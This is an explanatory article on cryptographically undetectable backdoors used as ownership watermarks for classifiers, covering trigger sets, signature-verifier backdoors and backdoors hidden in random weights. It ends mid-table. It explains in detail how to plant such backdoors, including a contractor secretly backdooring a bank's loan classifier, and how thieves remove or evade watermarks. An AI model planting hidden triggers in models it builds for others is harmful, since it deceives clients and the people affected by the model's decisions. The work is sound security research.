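# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors as unremovable watermarks for machine learning models

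## Secret triggers as ownership marks, and the cryptography behind them (to 2021)

A model watermark is a hidden property of a machine learning model that lets its owner show that a copy came from them. Suppose a company trains a network to classify photographs, and someone copies the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and sells classifications through a web interface under another name. The company suspects that the service runs on its network, but it can only send pictures and read the labels that come back. Any two competent classifiers agree on most ordinary pictures, so agreement on those proves very little. The company needs a set of inputs on which its own network, and practically no other, gives particular answers.

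A backdoor can provide ownership marks for a model. It consists of a procedure that trains the model with a hidden mechanism and another that uses a secret, the backdoor key, to alter an input so that the output changes. Security researchers first studied backdoors as sabotage, for instance by a contractor who trains a model for a client. Since 2022, cryptographers have built backdoors that provably no efficient observer can detect, and some researchers propose using them as watermarks that a thief could not remove. For this to work, researchers must also show that a thief cannot destroy a mark without finding it, and extend the proofs from small or specially built networks to the large, pre-trained models most worth stealing.

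### The owner and the thief

The thief has white-box access, meaning they have the full description of the model, including every weight. The owner has only black-box access to the stolen copy, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs. A good mark has to withstand white-box attack and still be checkable by black-box queries. Early watermarks for neural networks failed the second requirement. They were patterns written into the weights, and Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* that an owner cannot read such a pattern if the thief keeps the copy's weights private.

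The thief also runs the server that receives the owner's test pictures, and can compress, blur or add noise to every incoming picture. A trigger that depends on fine detail may then stop working, even though the network is unchanged. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the standard removal attacks. Other attacks in its classification change the weights, by further training or by deleting some of them. In the remaining kind, model extraction, the thief trains a new network on the stolen one's answers.

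### Trigger sets

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) developed the scheme that later work usually takes as its baseline. They gathered 100 abstract images unrelated to the classifier's task and gave each a random label from the task's categories, such as "automobile". During training, they added two of these images to every batch of ordinary ones. The backdoor key is the list of images and labels, and the scheme has no procedure for turning a new image into a trigger.

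The method works because such networks have far more weights than their task requires, so they can memorise a hundred arbitrary answers with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked network classified 93.81 percent of test pictures correctly, against 93.42 percent for an unmarked one. The marked network gave the chosen label for every trigger image, and the unmarked one did so for 7 percent of them. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs, accuracy was 66.51 percent with the mark and 66.64 percent without. There the marked network again gave the chosen label for every trigger image, and the unmarked one for none.

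A list of mislabeled images is weak evidence of ownership, since anyone can search for images that a network mislabels and then present them as a long-held secret. The owner therefore publishes a commitment to every trigger image and label before any dispute. A commitment hides its contents until the owner opens it, and the owner cannot change them after publishing it. Adi and colleagues suggest posting the commitments on a time-stamped public record such as a blockchain. In a dispute, the owner gives the images, the labels and the random strings that open the commitments to a judge, who does the following.

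1. The judge confirms that the labels really are wrong, because a correct label would be no evidence.
2. The judge checks that every image and label matches its published commitment.
3. The judge runs the suspect model on the images and accepts the claim if all but a small fraction ε of them produce the committed labels.

The check exposes the triggers, and anyone who learns them can train the network to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues therefore call the basic scheme privately verifiable and rely on the judge to keep the triggers secret. They offer two alternatives. The owner can embed several trigger sets and reveal one per dispute, though the network can hold only so many without losing accuracy. The owner can also use a zero-knowledge argument, a protocol that convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. They sketch one and leave a practically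 efficient version as an open problem. In that protocol the verifier also has the model, so an owner who can only query the stolen model through an interface still has to send the triggers to the thief's machine.

### How well the marks last

Adi and colleagues prove that a secure watermark can be built from a commitment scheme and a "strong" backdoor. A backdoor is strong, roughly, if any method that removes it from an accurate model could, in the same time, produce an accurate model from an arbitrary starting network. A thief would therefore save no time by removing the watermark instead of training a model from scratch. The theorem shows that the watermark is hard to remove if the backdoor is, but only experiments support the claim that a hundred abstract images make a strong backdoor.

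In those, the thief fine-tunes the network by continuing to train it on ordinary examples, with as many examples and passes as the original training used. Adi and colleagues tried four variants, which adjusted either the last layer or all layers and either kept or reset the output layer. Networks trained on the triggers from the start kept roughly the same trigger accuracy in all four. Networks trained on them only after ordinary training did worse, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the harshest variant removed much of the mark. The same difference helps against a thief who adds a second trigger set and claims the model, because fine-tuning sharply weakened the newer mark while the older one stayed.

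Moving the network to a new task reduced trigger accuracy more, to 72 percent after transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, another photograph collection, and to 24 percent after transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. The experimenters got these figures only by putting the original output layer back before testing, which an owner with black-box access could not do.

A year later Shafieinejad and colleagues removed the marks of this scheme and two others without knowing any of the triggers. In their black-box extraction attack, the attacker sends the marked network 20,000 to 30,000 unlabelled pictures from the same domain, records its answers and trains a fresh network on them. The new network learns the task but not the arbitrary answers to the triggers, because ordinary pictures exhibit only the task. A faster white-box version starts from the stolen weights, applies heavy regularisation (a penalty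 that shrinks weights towards zero) and then restores the lost accuracy by fine-tuning. An attack counted as successful only if trigger accuracy fell to the level of random guessing while test accuracy stayed close to the original. The tests covered only small image collections, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, and gave the attacker half of the original training pictures, without their labels. That favours the attacker, though unlabelled pictures are usually easier to get than labelled ones.

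*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) compared the method of Adi and colleagues with four successors on CIFAR-10. The tests used the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the small vision transformer ViT-S, although two of the successors ran only on ResNet-18. Each network got 200 triggers of one of four kinds: pictures with added noise, pictures with overlaid text, unrelated photographs of house numbers, or adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures with small changes computed to fool a classifier. The marked network was trained on 70 percent of the remaining training data, and the thief got the other 30 percent, about 15,000 pictures. The thief fine-tuned the network for 50 passes at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001.

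All five methods lost trigger accuracy, and none was consistently the best. In most cases the marks lasted better when every trigger had the same label, although varied labels are more convincing evidence of ownership. The 2018 marks probably held up better because Adi and colleagues fine-tuned at the learning rate on which the original training had ended, whereas Ngo and colleagues used rates 10 to 100 times their own final training rate, as a thief could also do.

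Ngo and colleagues then tried to restore the marks by training the fine-tuned copies for 30 passes on the owner's original data, without triggers. Trigger accuracy often rose again, in some cases to 100 percent. Recovery was clearest when the triggers were unrelated photographs and when the thief had fine-tuned at the lowest learning rate. It was weak for triggers made with overlaid text, and sometimes the mark got worse. They explain that mild fine-tuning leaves the weights in the same basin, a region from which further training on the original data leads back towards the original solution. An owner could use this method if they can get the suspect copy retrained, which Ngo and colleagues imagine being done by a service that sells fine-tuning or by a neutral party. Both options require much more than black-box access, and recovery is least reliable when the thief fine-tuned at a high learning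 rate.

After extraction, retraining did not help. The marks' trigger accuracy varied widely between methods, as these percentages show.

| Kind of trigger | Adi and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Entangled marks, ResNet-18 | Adi and colleagues, ViT-S | Perturbation-trained marks, ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.0 | 65.5 | 4.5 | 47.0 |
| Overlaid text | 1.5 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18.0 | 69.0 | 27.5 | 96.5 |
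| Adversarial images | 19.5 | 65.0 | 26.5 | 73.5 |

Entangled marks tie how the network internally processes triggers to how it processes ordinary pictures, so copying its behavior on ordinary pictures tends to copy the mark too. They lower accuracy on test pictures to about 82 percent, from 88 percent for a clean network. Perturbation-trained marks are trained to hold even in networks with slightly different weights. So extraction does not erase every trigger-set mark. The low figures for the original method are hard to use as evidence, however, because all triggers in this test shared the label "airplane". An unmarked network that happened to label a fifth of all house numbers "airplane" would score about the same as the 18 percent in the table.

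### What cryptographers mean by "cannot"

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, warn that work of this kind can turn into "cat-and-mouse games", in which each new backdoor goes undetected until someone thinks of a new test. Their alternative is to use the vocabulary of cryptography to define the attacker's task exactly, then prove that no attacker within a stated limit can do it.

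Every scheme has a security parameter n, which can be thought of as the length of the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and it may use random choices. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and every other such power. The usual example is the chance of guessing an n-digit binary key, 2⁻ⁿ. An attacker who efficiently repeats an attempt with a negligible chance of success still has a negligible chance overall. Both definitions describe growth, so an owner cannot work out from them alone how large n must be for a particular network. Goldwasser and colleagues note that in practice the inputs must have more dimensions than n, which is easy for photographs but harder for a loan application with a dozen fields.

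Indistinguishability is defined by how well an algorithm can guess which of two sources a single sample came from. Let p be the probability that the algorithm answers "first" when the sample came from the first source, and q the probability that it answers "first" when the sample came from the second. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if |p − q| is negligible for every efficient algorithm. They are statistically indistinguishable, which is a stronger property, if |p − q| is negligible even for algorithms with unlimited time. Proofs of computational indistinguishability are nearly always conditional. They show that anyone who could tell the sources apart could also solve a well-studied problem for which nobody knows an efficient method.

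A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The usual security requirement is that a forger who can obtain signatures on any messages it chooses still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message and signature pair that it was not given. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Signatures are useful to an owner who must check a model repeatedly, because each check uses up part of a trigger set, whereas a signing key can produce a fresh signature for every new message and the old signatures don't help a forger.

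### Four properties of a mark

A watermark is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a marked model from an unmarked one noticeably better than by guessing. A claim of undetectability must specify the honest training procedure, meaning the ordinary algorithm whose output the marked model must resemble, and the observer's access to the model. A mark that can't be detected through queries may be obvious to someone who reads the weights. Trigger sets are detectable with this white-box access, at least on MNIST. Shafieinejad and colleagues trained many networks with and without marks, recorded the first layer's weights and the average activity of each layer, and trained a classifier that separated the two groups accurately. The attack requires a thief to know the marking method and be able to train many models.

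A watermark is unremovable if no efficient thief can turn the marked model into one that is still good but no longer passes the owner's test. Adi and colleagues state this as a game. The thief receives the marked model, the public commitments and access to correct labels, then hands back a model, and wins if it is about as accurate as the original and fails the check. Taken literally, no scheme can satisfy this definition, because training is itself an efficient algorithm and the thief could ignore the stolen model and train a new one. In their proof Adi and colleagues get around the problem by allowing the thief much less time than training takes. Shafieinejad and colleagues ration labels instead: in their black-box attack the thief may work as long as an honest trainer but has no correct labels beyond the stolen model's answers. The second limit seems closer to commercial reality wherever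 the data cost more than the computing. (Persistence, in the cryptographic sense of a model that further gradient descent leaves unchanged, is a narrower property than unremovability.)

Undetectability does not by itself make a watermark unremovable. Both removal attacks of 2019 work without the thief looking for a mark or knowing whether there is one. A cautious thief can therefore apply either attack to every stolen model and accept a small loss of accuracy.

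Unforgeability means that nobody without the key can produce evidence that passes the owner's test. According to Choi and colleagues, a forger usually takes some base images, assigns them random labels and adjusts added noise until the stolen network gives those labels. Dated commitments help because the forger's are dated later than the owner's. Choi and colleagues make forgery harder by having the owner compute each trigger from the previous one with a one-way hash function, starting from a secret seed, and derive the labels from the owner's digital signature. A forger can tune images to fit the labels or build a valid hash chain, but has no known way to do both.

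The number of matches that should convince a judge is calculated separately. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues estimated that a guessed chain of 100 triggers has less than a one in ten million chance of matching 14 or more labels. This low threshold works only if the claimant cannot choose the labels. When they fed ten million random inputs to such a network, it assigned 99.6 percent of them to one class and none to five of the ten classes, so a claimant who could choose that class every time would match almost all the labels.

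The trigger sets of 2018 show that a watermark can be unforgeable but removable. Adi and colleagues prove that an efficient forger who has only the public key cannot open the commitments, but model extraction still removes the mark.

A mark has the fourth property, non-replicability, if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. This matters to an owner because every check sends triggered inputs to the thief's server, which can log them. Goldwasser and colleagues define the property by comparing two attackers, one who has only the model and one who can also request triggered versions of inputs of their choice. The second must have at most a negligible advantage over the first in finding a new pair of similar inputs with different outputs. The definition is comparative because ordinary networks already have adversarial examples, so an absolute ban on finding such pairs might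 be impossible to meet. Non-replicability can also occur without the other properties. The backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues build from digital signatures is non-replicable but may be visible to anyone who reads the network. The one they hide in random weights is undetectable even with white-box access, but a single triggered input reveals its key.

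## Backdoors built from digital signatures (2022)

Goldwasser and colleagues present their first construction as an attack. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the classifier on past applications that the company has never seen and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key that lets it sell customers a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. The paper mentions watermarks only in its review of earlier work, where Goldwasser and colleagues say that Adi and colleagues had suggested one and that others had since attacked it.

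Later researchers applied the same mathematics to watermarking, where the model's owner is the trainer who hides the backdoor and a thief is the client who looks for it.

### A backdoor as two algorithms

The honest training procedure, called Train, receives labelled examples from some data distribution and the security parameter n. It returns a classifier h that labels every input +1 or −1. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two efficient algorithms:

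- **Backdoor** receives the same things as Train and returns a classifier h′ together with a backdoor key.
- **Activate** receives an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ for which h′ gives the opposite label. The distance between x and x′ must not exceed a fixed limit γ.

Distance can mean the number of changed coordinates or Euclidean distance. For models that output a number between −1 and 1, Activate also takes a target of +1 or −1, and the model's output on x′ must be within a tolerance β of that target.

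Secrecy is a separate condition. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, h′ without its key is computationally indistinguishable from h. The definition has white-box, black-box and statistical-query versions. In the statistical-query version, the observer learns only averages over the data distribution, such as the model's error rate, and these may differ by at most a small ε between h and h′.

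A client who sees only a reported accuracy figure has statistical-query access. Goldwasser and colleagues include statistical-query undetectability for completeness and build nothing specifically for it. Despite the similar name, it is far weaker than statistical undetectability, in which the observer has unlimited time.

Because the definition compares h′ with h, a backdoored model is as accurate as an honest one. If Train reliably produced accurate classifiers and Backdoor did not, an observer could tell them apart by measuring errors. For the same reason, triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data. Undetectability also depends on the choice of Train. If Train already produced networks with some odd component, finding that component in a suspect model would not show that the model had a backdoor.

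### A checksum that anyone can copy

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor that needs no cryptography. The trainer divides the d coordinates of the input into n groups and picks a secret string v of n random bits. For each group, the network counts the coordinates that are zero or positive and records 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. If the n recorded bits equal v, the network outputs the sign of one coordinate that the trainer chose in advance. Otherwise it outputs what the original classifier would.

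This example has 12 inputs in 3 groups of 4, with v = 110, and the sixth input sets the output. The key holder wants to change the input below so that the network labels it −1.

| Group | Original values | Parity | Secret bit | Altered values | New parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.7, 0.1, −0.2, −0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.7, −0.1, −0.2, −0.9 | 1 |
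| 3 | 1.1, 0.4, −0.6, 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −1.1, 0.4, −0.6, 0.2 | 0 |

Groups 1 and 3 have the wrong parity, so the key holder changes one sign in each. Group 2 has the right parity, but the sixth input, 0.1, must become negative, so the key holder changes a second sign in that group to restore its parity. This makes four changes, the most that three groups can require (n groups require at most n + 1). Every input keeps its magnitude.

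For a random v, any given input satisfies the checksum with probability 2⁻ⁿ. That is one in eight here, but Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind an n of around 2,048, for which an accidental match will never happen in practice. The backdoored network therefore agrees with the original on almost every input.

Others can learn to use the checksum backdoor. Anyone who reads the network finds the groups and v. An observer who knows only the groups can get v by computing the parities of a single triggered input. Even without the groups, an observer can collect triggered inputs, which all satisfy the same parity equations, and recover those equations by linear algebra. In the 12-input example, this takes at least ten sufficiently varied inputs. If an owner used the checksum as a watermark, a thief who logged enough ownership checks could learn to pass them.

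*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in a backdoor that looks for a password in the least significant bits of the input. The model must contain the password to check the input for it, so anyone who can read the model can use the backdoor.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

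The trainer now generates the two keys of a digital signature scheme, keeps the signing key secret and puts only the public verification key in the model. Suppose that inputs are strings of d bits and signatures are n bits long, with d larger than n + 1. The model reads each input as three parts (w, y, s), where s has n bits, y is a single bit and w is everything else. It then does one of two things:

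- If s is a valid signature of the message (w, y), it outputs +1 when y is 0 and −1 when y is 1.
- Otherwise it outputs h(w, y, s), the original classifier's answer.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To activate the backdoor, the key holder leaves w unchanged, sets y to the desired output, signs (w, y) and replaces s with the signature. This changes at most n + 1 bits and forces the output exactly, so the tolerance β is zero. The signature covers w as well as y, so a signature copied from one input to another is invalid. When the inputs are real numbers, the sign of each coordinate can encode one bit.

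Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, this backdoor is black-box undetectable and non-replicable for any honest training procedure.

### Why queries do not reveal the backdoor

The models h and h′ give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An efficient observer that could tell them apart with a noticeable advantage would therefore have to send such an input noticeably often, and a forger could use that observer to break the signature scheme.

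1. The forger receives a verification key, trains h honestly and attaches a verifier containing that key. None of this requires the signing key.
2. The forger runs the observer and answers its queries with the resulting model.
3. The forger checks every query against the verification key and hands over the first valid message and signature it finds.

The forger has never seen a genuine signature, so its success would contradict the security of the scheme. Hence no such observer exists.

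The argument still works if the observer can read the model, because the description of h′ contains only h and a public key. Someone with all the weights may notice that the model includes a verifier, but still cannot find an input on which h′ and h disagree. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) makes the same distinction between detecting the backdoor and finding an input that triggers it.

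The theorem rests on the existence of one-way functions, which suffice to build such signatures. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) call this the minimal cryptographic assumption in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Anyone who rejects it must also reject all secure digital signatures, which cannot exist without one-way functions.

### Why triggered inputs do not help a copyist

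Goldwasser and colleagues prove non-replicability by taking any efficient attacker who can request triggered inputs from Activate and constructing a second one who has only the model and succeeds almost as often. An attacker succeeds by producing two inputs, within distance γ of each other, that h′ labels differently.

The game must bar the attacker from reusing triggered inputs it was given. Otherwise, the attacker could pair one with an untriggered neighbour and claim a new discovery. The paper's definition applies this rule only to the second input of the pair, so an attacker could evade it by listing the two in reverse order. The rule should cover both inputs, and the proof works with that change.

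The first step is to show that neither input in the winning pair contains a valid signature. The attacker received signed inputs from Activate, but the rule excludes those, and any other signed input would be a forgery. This step requires the signatures to be *strongly* unforgeable. Ordinary unforgeability prevents signatures on new messages, but it might let someone turn an old signature into a different valid signature on the same message, and so make a new triggered input from an old one. Strong unforgeability prevents this too.

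The second step constructs the attacker who has only the model. This attacker generates a fresh pair of keys, replaces the verification key in h′ with the new one and runs the first attacker on the altered model. It holds the new signing key, so it can answer every request for a triggered input. The first attacker cannot detect the substitution because the new keys look just like the original ones. It produces two nearby inputs with different labels, neither of which contains a valid signature under the new key, so the difference must come from h. The real h′ also gives these two inputs different labels, unless one of them contains a valid signature under the original key, which happens with negligible probability.

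Seeing triggered inputs therefore does not let an attacker do anything it could not do without them. Even if a classifier has no adversarial examples before the trainer adds the backdoor, afterwards every input has a close neighbour with the opposite label, and nobody without the signing key can find one efficiently.

### Any classifier, without retraining

The construction uses h as a finished component, so the trainer does not have to adjust h's weights or see its training data. h may classify text, photographs or loan records. The main practical requirement is that the input has room for a signature. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra later built the scheme for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). They could fit a 512-bit signature into the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, but not a quantum-resistant signature of about 19,000 bits.

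The theory allows much smaller changes relative to the input. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, explain that if a classifier errs on even one percent of random d-bit inputs, almost every input lies within roughly √d bit changes of an error. A signature backdoor can work with dᵋ changes for any fixed ε above zero, however small, which can be far fewer than √d when d is very large. But for 3,072 coordinates, √d is about 55, well below 512. The number of changes matters more to a saboteur than to an owner, whose test inputs only have to look ordinary enough for the thief's server to answer them.

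If the final model must be a neural network, the trainer must also build the verifier out of neurons. A neuron that outputs 1 when a weighted sum reaches a threshold can perform basic logical operations. With two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2, it computes "and". Networks of such neurons can carry out any verification procedure, though a long one might need many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the number of layers by having the signer attach a complete record of the verification to the signature. The network can then check all the steps of the record at the same time and combine the results in one large "and". This gives the verifier a fixed depth c, so adding it to a network with d layers produces a network with c or d layers, whichever is larger. The record also makes the signature longer, so every triggered input has more changed bits.

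Lattice signatures give a more compact design. Their security comes from the difficulty of finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In a scheme by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert, a signature is valid if it satisfies a set of equations modulo some number q. Each equation sums products of one message bit and one signature bit, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. Goldwasser and colleagues check these equations in four layers.

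1. The first layer multiplies every message bit by every signature bit.
2. The second computes, for each equation, the difference z between its two sides and outputs sin(πz/q), which is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q.
3. The third outputs 1 for each value close to zero and 0 for the rest.
4. The fourth outputs 1 only if all the equations passed.

In a small example, let q be 8, the message be 11, and the two signature bits be a and b. The four products are then a, b, a and b. Suppose the only equation is 3a + 5b + 6a + 7b ≡ 4 (mod 8). For the signature 01, the left side is 12, so z = 12 − 4 = 8, the sine is 0, and the network accepts. For the signature 10, the left side is 9, so z = 9 − 4 = 5, the sine is about 0.92, and the network rejects. A real scheme has so many bits and equations that nobody without the signing key knows how to find a solution. Even approximate solutions are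 hard to find, so the third layer can safely accept values near zero.

Any network with at least four layers can therefore contain this verifier without becoming deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues think the added layers look more like a naturally trained network than a general-purpose circuit would, but they could not use this to prove white-box undetectability. An inspector might well be suspicious of sine neurons in an ordinary image classifier.

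### The signature backdoor as a watermark

To prove ownership with this construction, a model's owner could publish a dated commitment to the verification key before any dispute. When a suspect service appears, a judge picks some ordinary inputs and a random target label for each. The owner signs them, and the judge sends the signed inputs to the service. A marked two-class model returns every target. The signatures are only noise to an unmarked model, so it would match 20 random targets with a probability of about one in a million.

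The arrangement provides fresh tests for every dispute and does not reduce the model's accuracy. It also lets the judge, rather than the claimant, choose the inputs and labels.

However, a verifier is easy to add, so a thief can falsely claim ownership by attaching a second one to the stolen copy and passing the same test with their own key. The dates of the commitments would settle that dispute, as they do for trigger sets. A test on the owner's original model would also settle it, because the thief's key has no effect there.

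A thief with the weights can instead find the verifier and delete it, which leaves h, exactly as accurate as before. Michael Kim, one of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine that the verifier might be just a separate piece of Python code attached to the network, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that anyone holding the weights could inspect the verification circuit directly. Deleting the verifier requires no training data. That makes the mark easier to remove than the trigger sets of 2018, where the thief had to retrain the network or train a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that such a backdoor can survive further gradient descent does not cover deleting a component.

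The thief may not even have to modify the model. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that a user can write zeros or random bits over the coordinates where a signature would go before passing each input to the model. This destroys every signature, though the user has to know or guess where signatures belong. A thief who finds the verification key could also use it to recognise the owner's tests and answer only those with the original classifier.

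Black-box undetectability works against the owner when a thief uses model extraction, which means training a new network on the model's answers. The thief will practically never send a validly signed input, so the answers are the same as h would have given. The new network is therefore the same as one extracted from an unmarked model, with no trace of the signing key. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra acknowledge that their version does not protect against extraction, and suggest limiting the number of queries or authenticating users. Those measures might protect the owner's own service, but they cannot stop someone from querying a stolen copy on their own computer.

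### Can a backdoor be both hidden and impossible to copy?

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. A watermark needs both properties because a thief can inspect the model's weights, which would reveal a signature verifier that wasn't hidden, and can see the triggered inputs that the owner uses to test the model.

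Goldwasser and colleagues expect that obfuscating the model, that is, rewriting it so that nobody can understand its inner workings, might make the verifier harder to remove without ruining the classifier. But they conclude that indistinguishability obfuscation, the form that cryptographers know how to construct, does not by itself provide white-box undetectability. It guarantees only that the obfuscated versions of two programs look alike if the programs compute the same function, and h and h′ compute different functions. An obfuscated model also looks nothing like an ordinarily trained one. Or Zamir, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that it "would look like some long list of crappy lines", which might arouse suspicion without proving anything.

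Kalavasis and colleagues later achieved both properties by changing the comparison. Their honest training procedure obfuscates every finished network, whether or not it has a backdoor. They think the same is unlikely to be possible for arbitrary training procedures. For example, if a procedure makes no random choices, an observer who has the training data can run it again and compare the weights, and any difference exposes the backdoor. Someone who wants to hide a backdoor from white-box inspection therefore needs an honest procedure that uses randomness, and has to hide the backdoor in that randomness.

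## Backdoors hidden in random weights (2022)

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random-feature learning in 2007 as a way to learn curved boundaries between classes with little computation. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Training adjusts only the output layer, which takes a weighted sum of the hidden layer's values and returns its sign. Goldwasser and colleagues plant a backdoor in the random numbers and carry out the rest of the procedure honestly.

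They do this for two kinds of hidden layer, one of cosines and one of ReLUs (units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero). In both cases the observer has white-box access.

### Cosine networks

An honest trainer builds a cosine network for inputs with d coordinates as follows.

1. For each of m features, the trainer draws a row g of d weights from the standard normal distribution and a phase b between 0 and 1.
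2. The feature's value on an input x is φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)). Here ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries.
3. The trainer computes the features of every training example and looks for output weights w₁, …, wₘ such that the sign of the score w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x) usually matches the label.

Inputs that lie close together have similar features. Over many features, the average product of two inputs' features is proportional to exp(−2π²r²), where r is the distance between the inputs. At a distance of 0.5, this average is below 1 percent of its maximum, so the network treats inputs that far apart as almost unrelated. The theory behind the method calls for somewhat more features than coordinates.

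The dishonest trainer changes only how the rows are drawn in step 1. A client could demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data, but this would not rule out the backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

### Weights in thin layers

The altered rows come from a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues introduced in *Continuous LWE* (2020). Someone picks a secret direction u, a vector of length 1 in n dimensions, and publishes many samples (y, z). Each y is a random normal vector, and

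z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1),

where γ is a fixed number of at least 2√n, e is a small normal error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. If γ is 20 and ⟨y, u⟩ is 0.37, then γ⟨y, u⟩ is 7.4 and z is 0.4 plus the error. The problem is to tell such samples from ones in which z is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to y.

Suppose we keep only the samples whose z is close to 1/2. For these, γ⟨y, u⟩ is close to a half-integer such as 7.5 or −12.5, so the vectors y lie in thin layers spaced 1/γ apart along the direction u and are normally distributed in every other direction. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The trainer uses such vectors as the rows of the hidden layer, and the backdoor key is the vector γu.

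This changes each row very little. If the key has length 20, a trainer could get almost the same distribution by drawing an ordinary row and shifting it by at most 0.025 along the key's direction, so that its inner product with the key reaches the nearest half-integer.

Goldwasser and colleagues also want a key that alters few coordinates of the input. They therefore make the pancakes in a smaller number of dimensions, scatter those dimensions over random positions among the d coordinates, and fill the rest of each row with ordinary normal numbers. Their lemma says that for any whole numbers b and c they can choose the key and the rows so that:

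- the key has d^(1/c) non-zero entries and length 2d^(1/(2c));
- each row's product with the key is within d^(−b) of a half-integer, except with negligible probability;
- no efficient algorithm can tell the rows from ordinary ones, provided that certain lattice problems are hard.

### Why the label changes

To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds the key to the input, so x′ = x + key. Take a feature whose row has a product of 7.5 with the key. The addition increases the angle inside the cosine by 2π × 7.5 = 15π. If A is the original angle, the angle-sum identity gives

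cos(A + 15π) = cos A cos 15π − sin A sin 15π = −cos A,

because cos 15π is −1 and sin 15π is 0. Any other half-integer has the same effect, since it also adds an odd multiple of π. Here is a network with three features.

| Output weight | ⟨g, x⟩ + b | Feature | ⟨g, key⟩ | ⟨g, x′⟩ + b | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 7.5 | 7.60 | −0.81 |
| 2/3 | 3.30 | −0.31 | −12.5 | −9.20 | 0.31 |
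| 1/3 | −1.95 | 0.95 | 30.5 | 28.55 | −0.95 |

The score changes from 0.65 to −0.65, which flips the label. The argument doesn't depend on the output weights, so the trainer can plant the backdoor before training the output layer.

In the construction, the products are only close to half-integers, so each feature becomes close to the negative of its original value. If the output weights form a vector of length 1, the error in the score is at most 2π√m · d^(−b). The label is certain to change if the original score is further from zero than this bound.

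### What the theorem assumes

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore need a margin assumption. Training must return output weights of total length 1, and every valid input must have a score at least m^(−a) away from zero, for some constant a. No cosine network can satisfy this on a continuous range of inputs that includes both labels, because the score must pass through zero between them. Digital inputs are discrete, so they can skip the values where the score is too close to zero. If only some inputs have the margin, the backdoor still works for those. An owner testing a suspect model could choose inputs on which the original model's score is far from zero.

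Under this assumption, the backdoor provably works for any data distribution and any efficient way of training the output layer, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples. Activating the backdoor changes at most d^(1/c) of the input's coordinates and moves the input a distance of 2d^(1/(2c)). The backdoor is white-box undetectable if quantum computers cannot efficiently solve one or both of two lattice problems: estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a polynomial factor, or finding a full set of independent lattice vectors that are close to the shortest possible.

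The proof of undetectability is by contradiction. Suppose some algorithm could recognise backdoored networks. Then anyone could test whether a batch of rows were pancakes by using them as a hidden layer, training the output layer as usual and running the algorithm on the resulting network. The lemma rules out such a test.

The lemma relies on a proof by Bruna and colleagues that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for these lattice problems, even on the hardest lattices. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) strengthened the evidence that CLWE is hard by giving a direct reduction to it from ordinary learning with errors, the integer version of the problem and the basis of much lattice cryptography. An efficient algorithm for CLWE would therefore also yield a non-quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice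 problems.

Bruna and colleagues also show, without any assumption, that methods using only averages over the samples need exponentially many averages to find the layers when γ is of order √n, even if each average is extremely precise. Goldwasser and colleagues take such bounds as evidence that spectral defences, which search for directions of unusual variance, will miss the backdoor.

### A key with 100 entries

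Let d be 1,000,000, roughly the number of colour values in a 577-by-577-pixel photograph. The constant c then determines the size of the key.

| c | Non-zero entries in the key | Length of the key |
|---|---|---|
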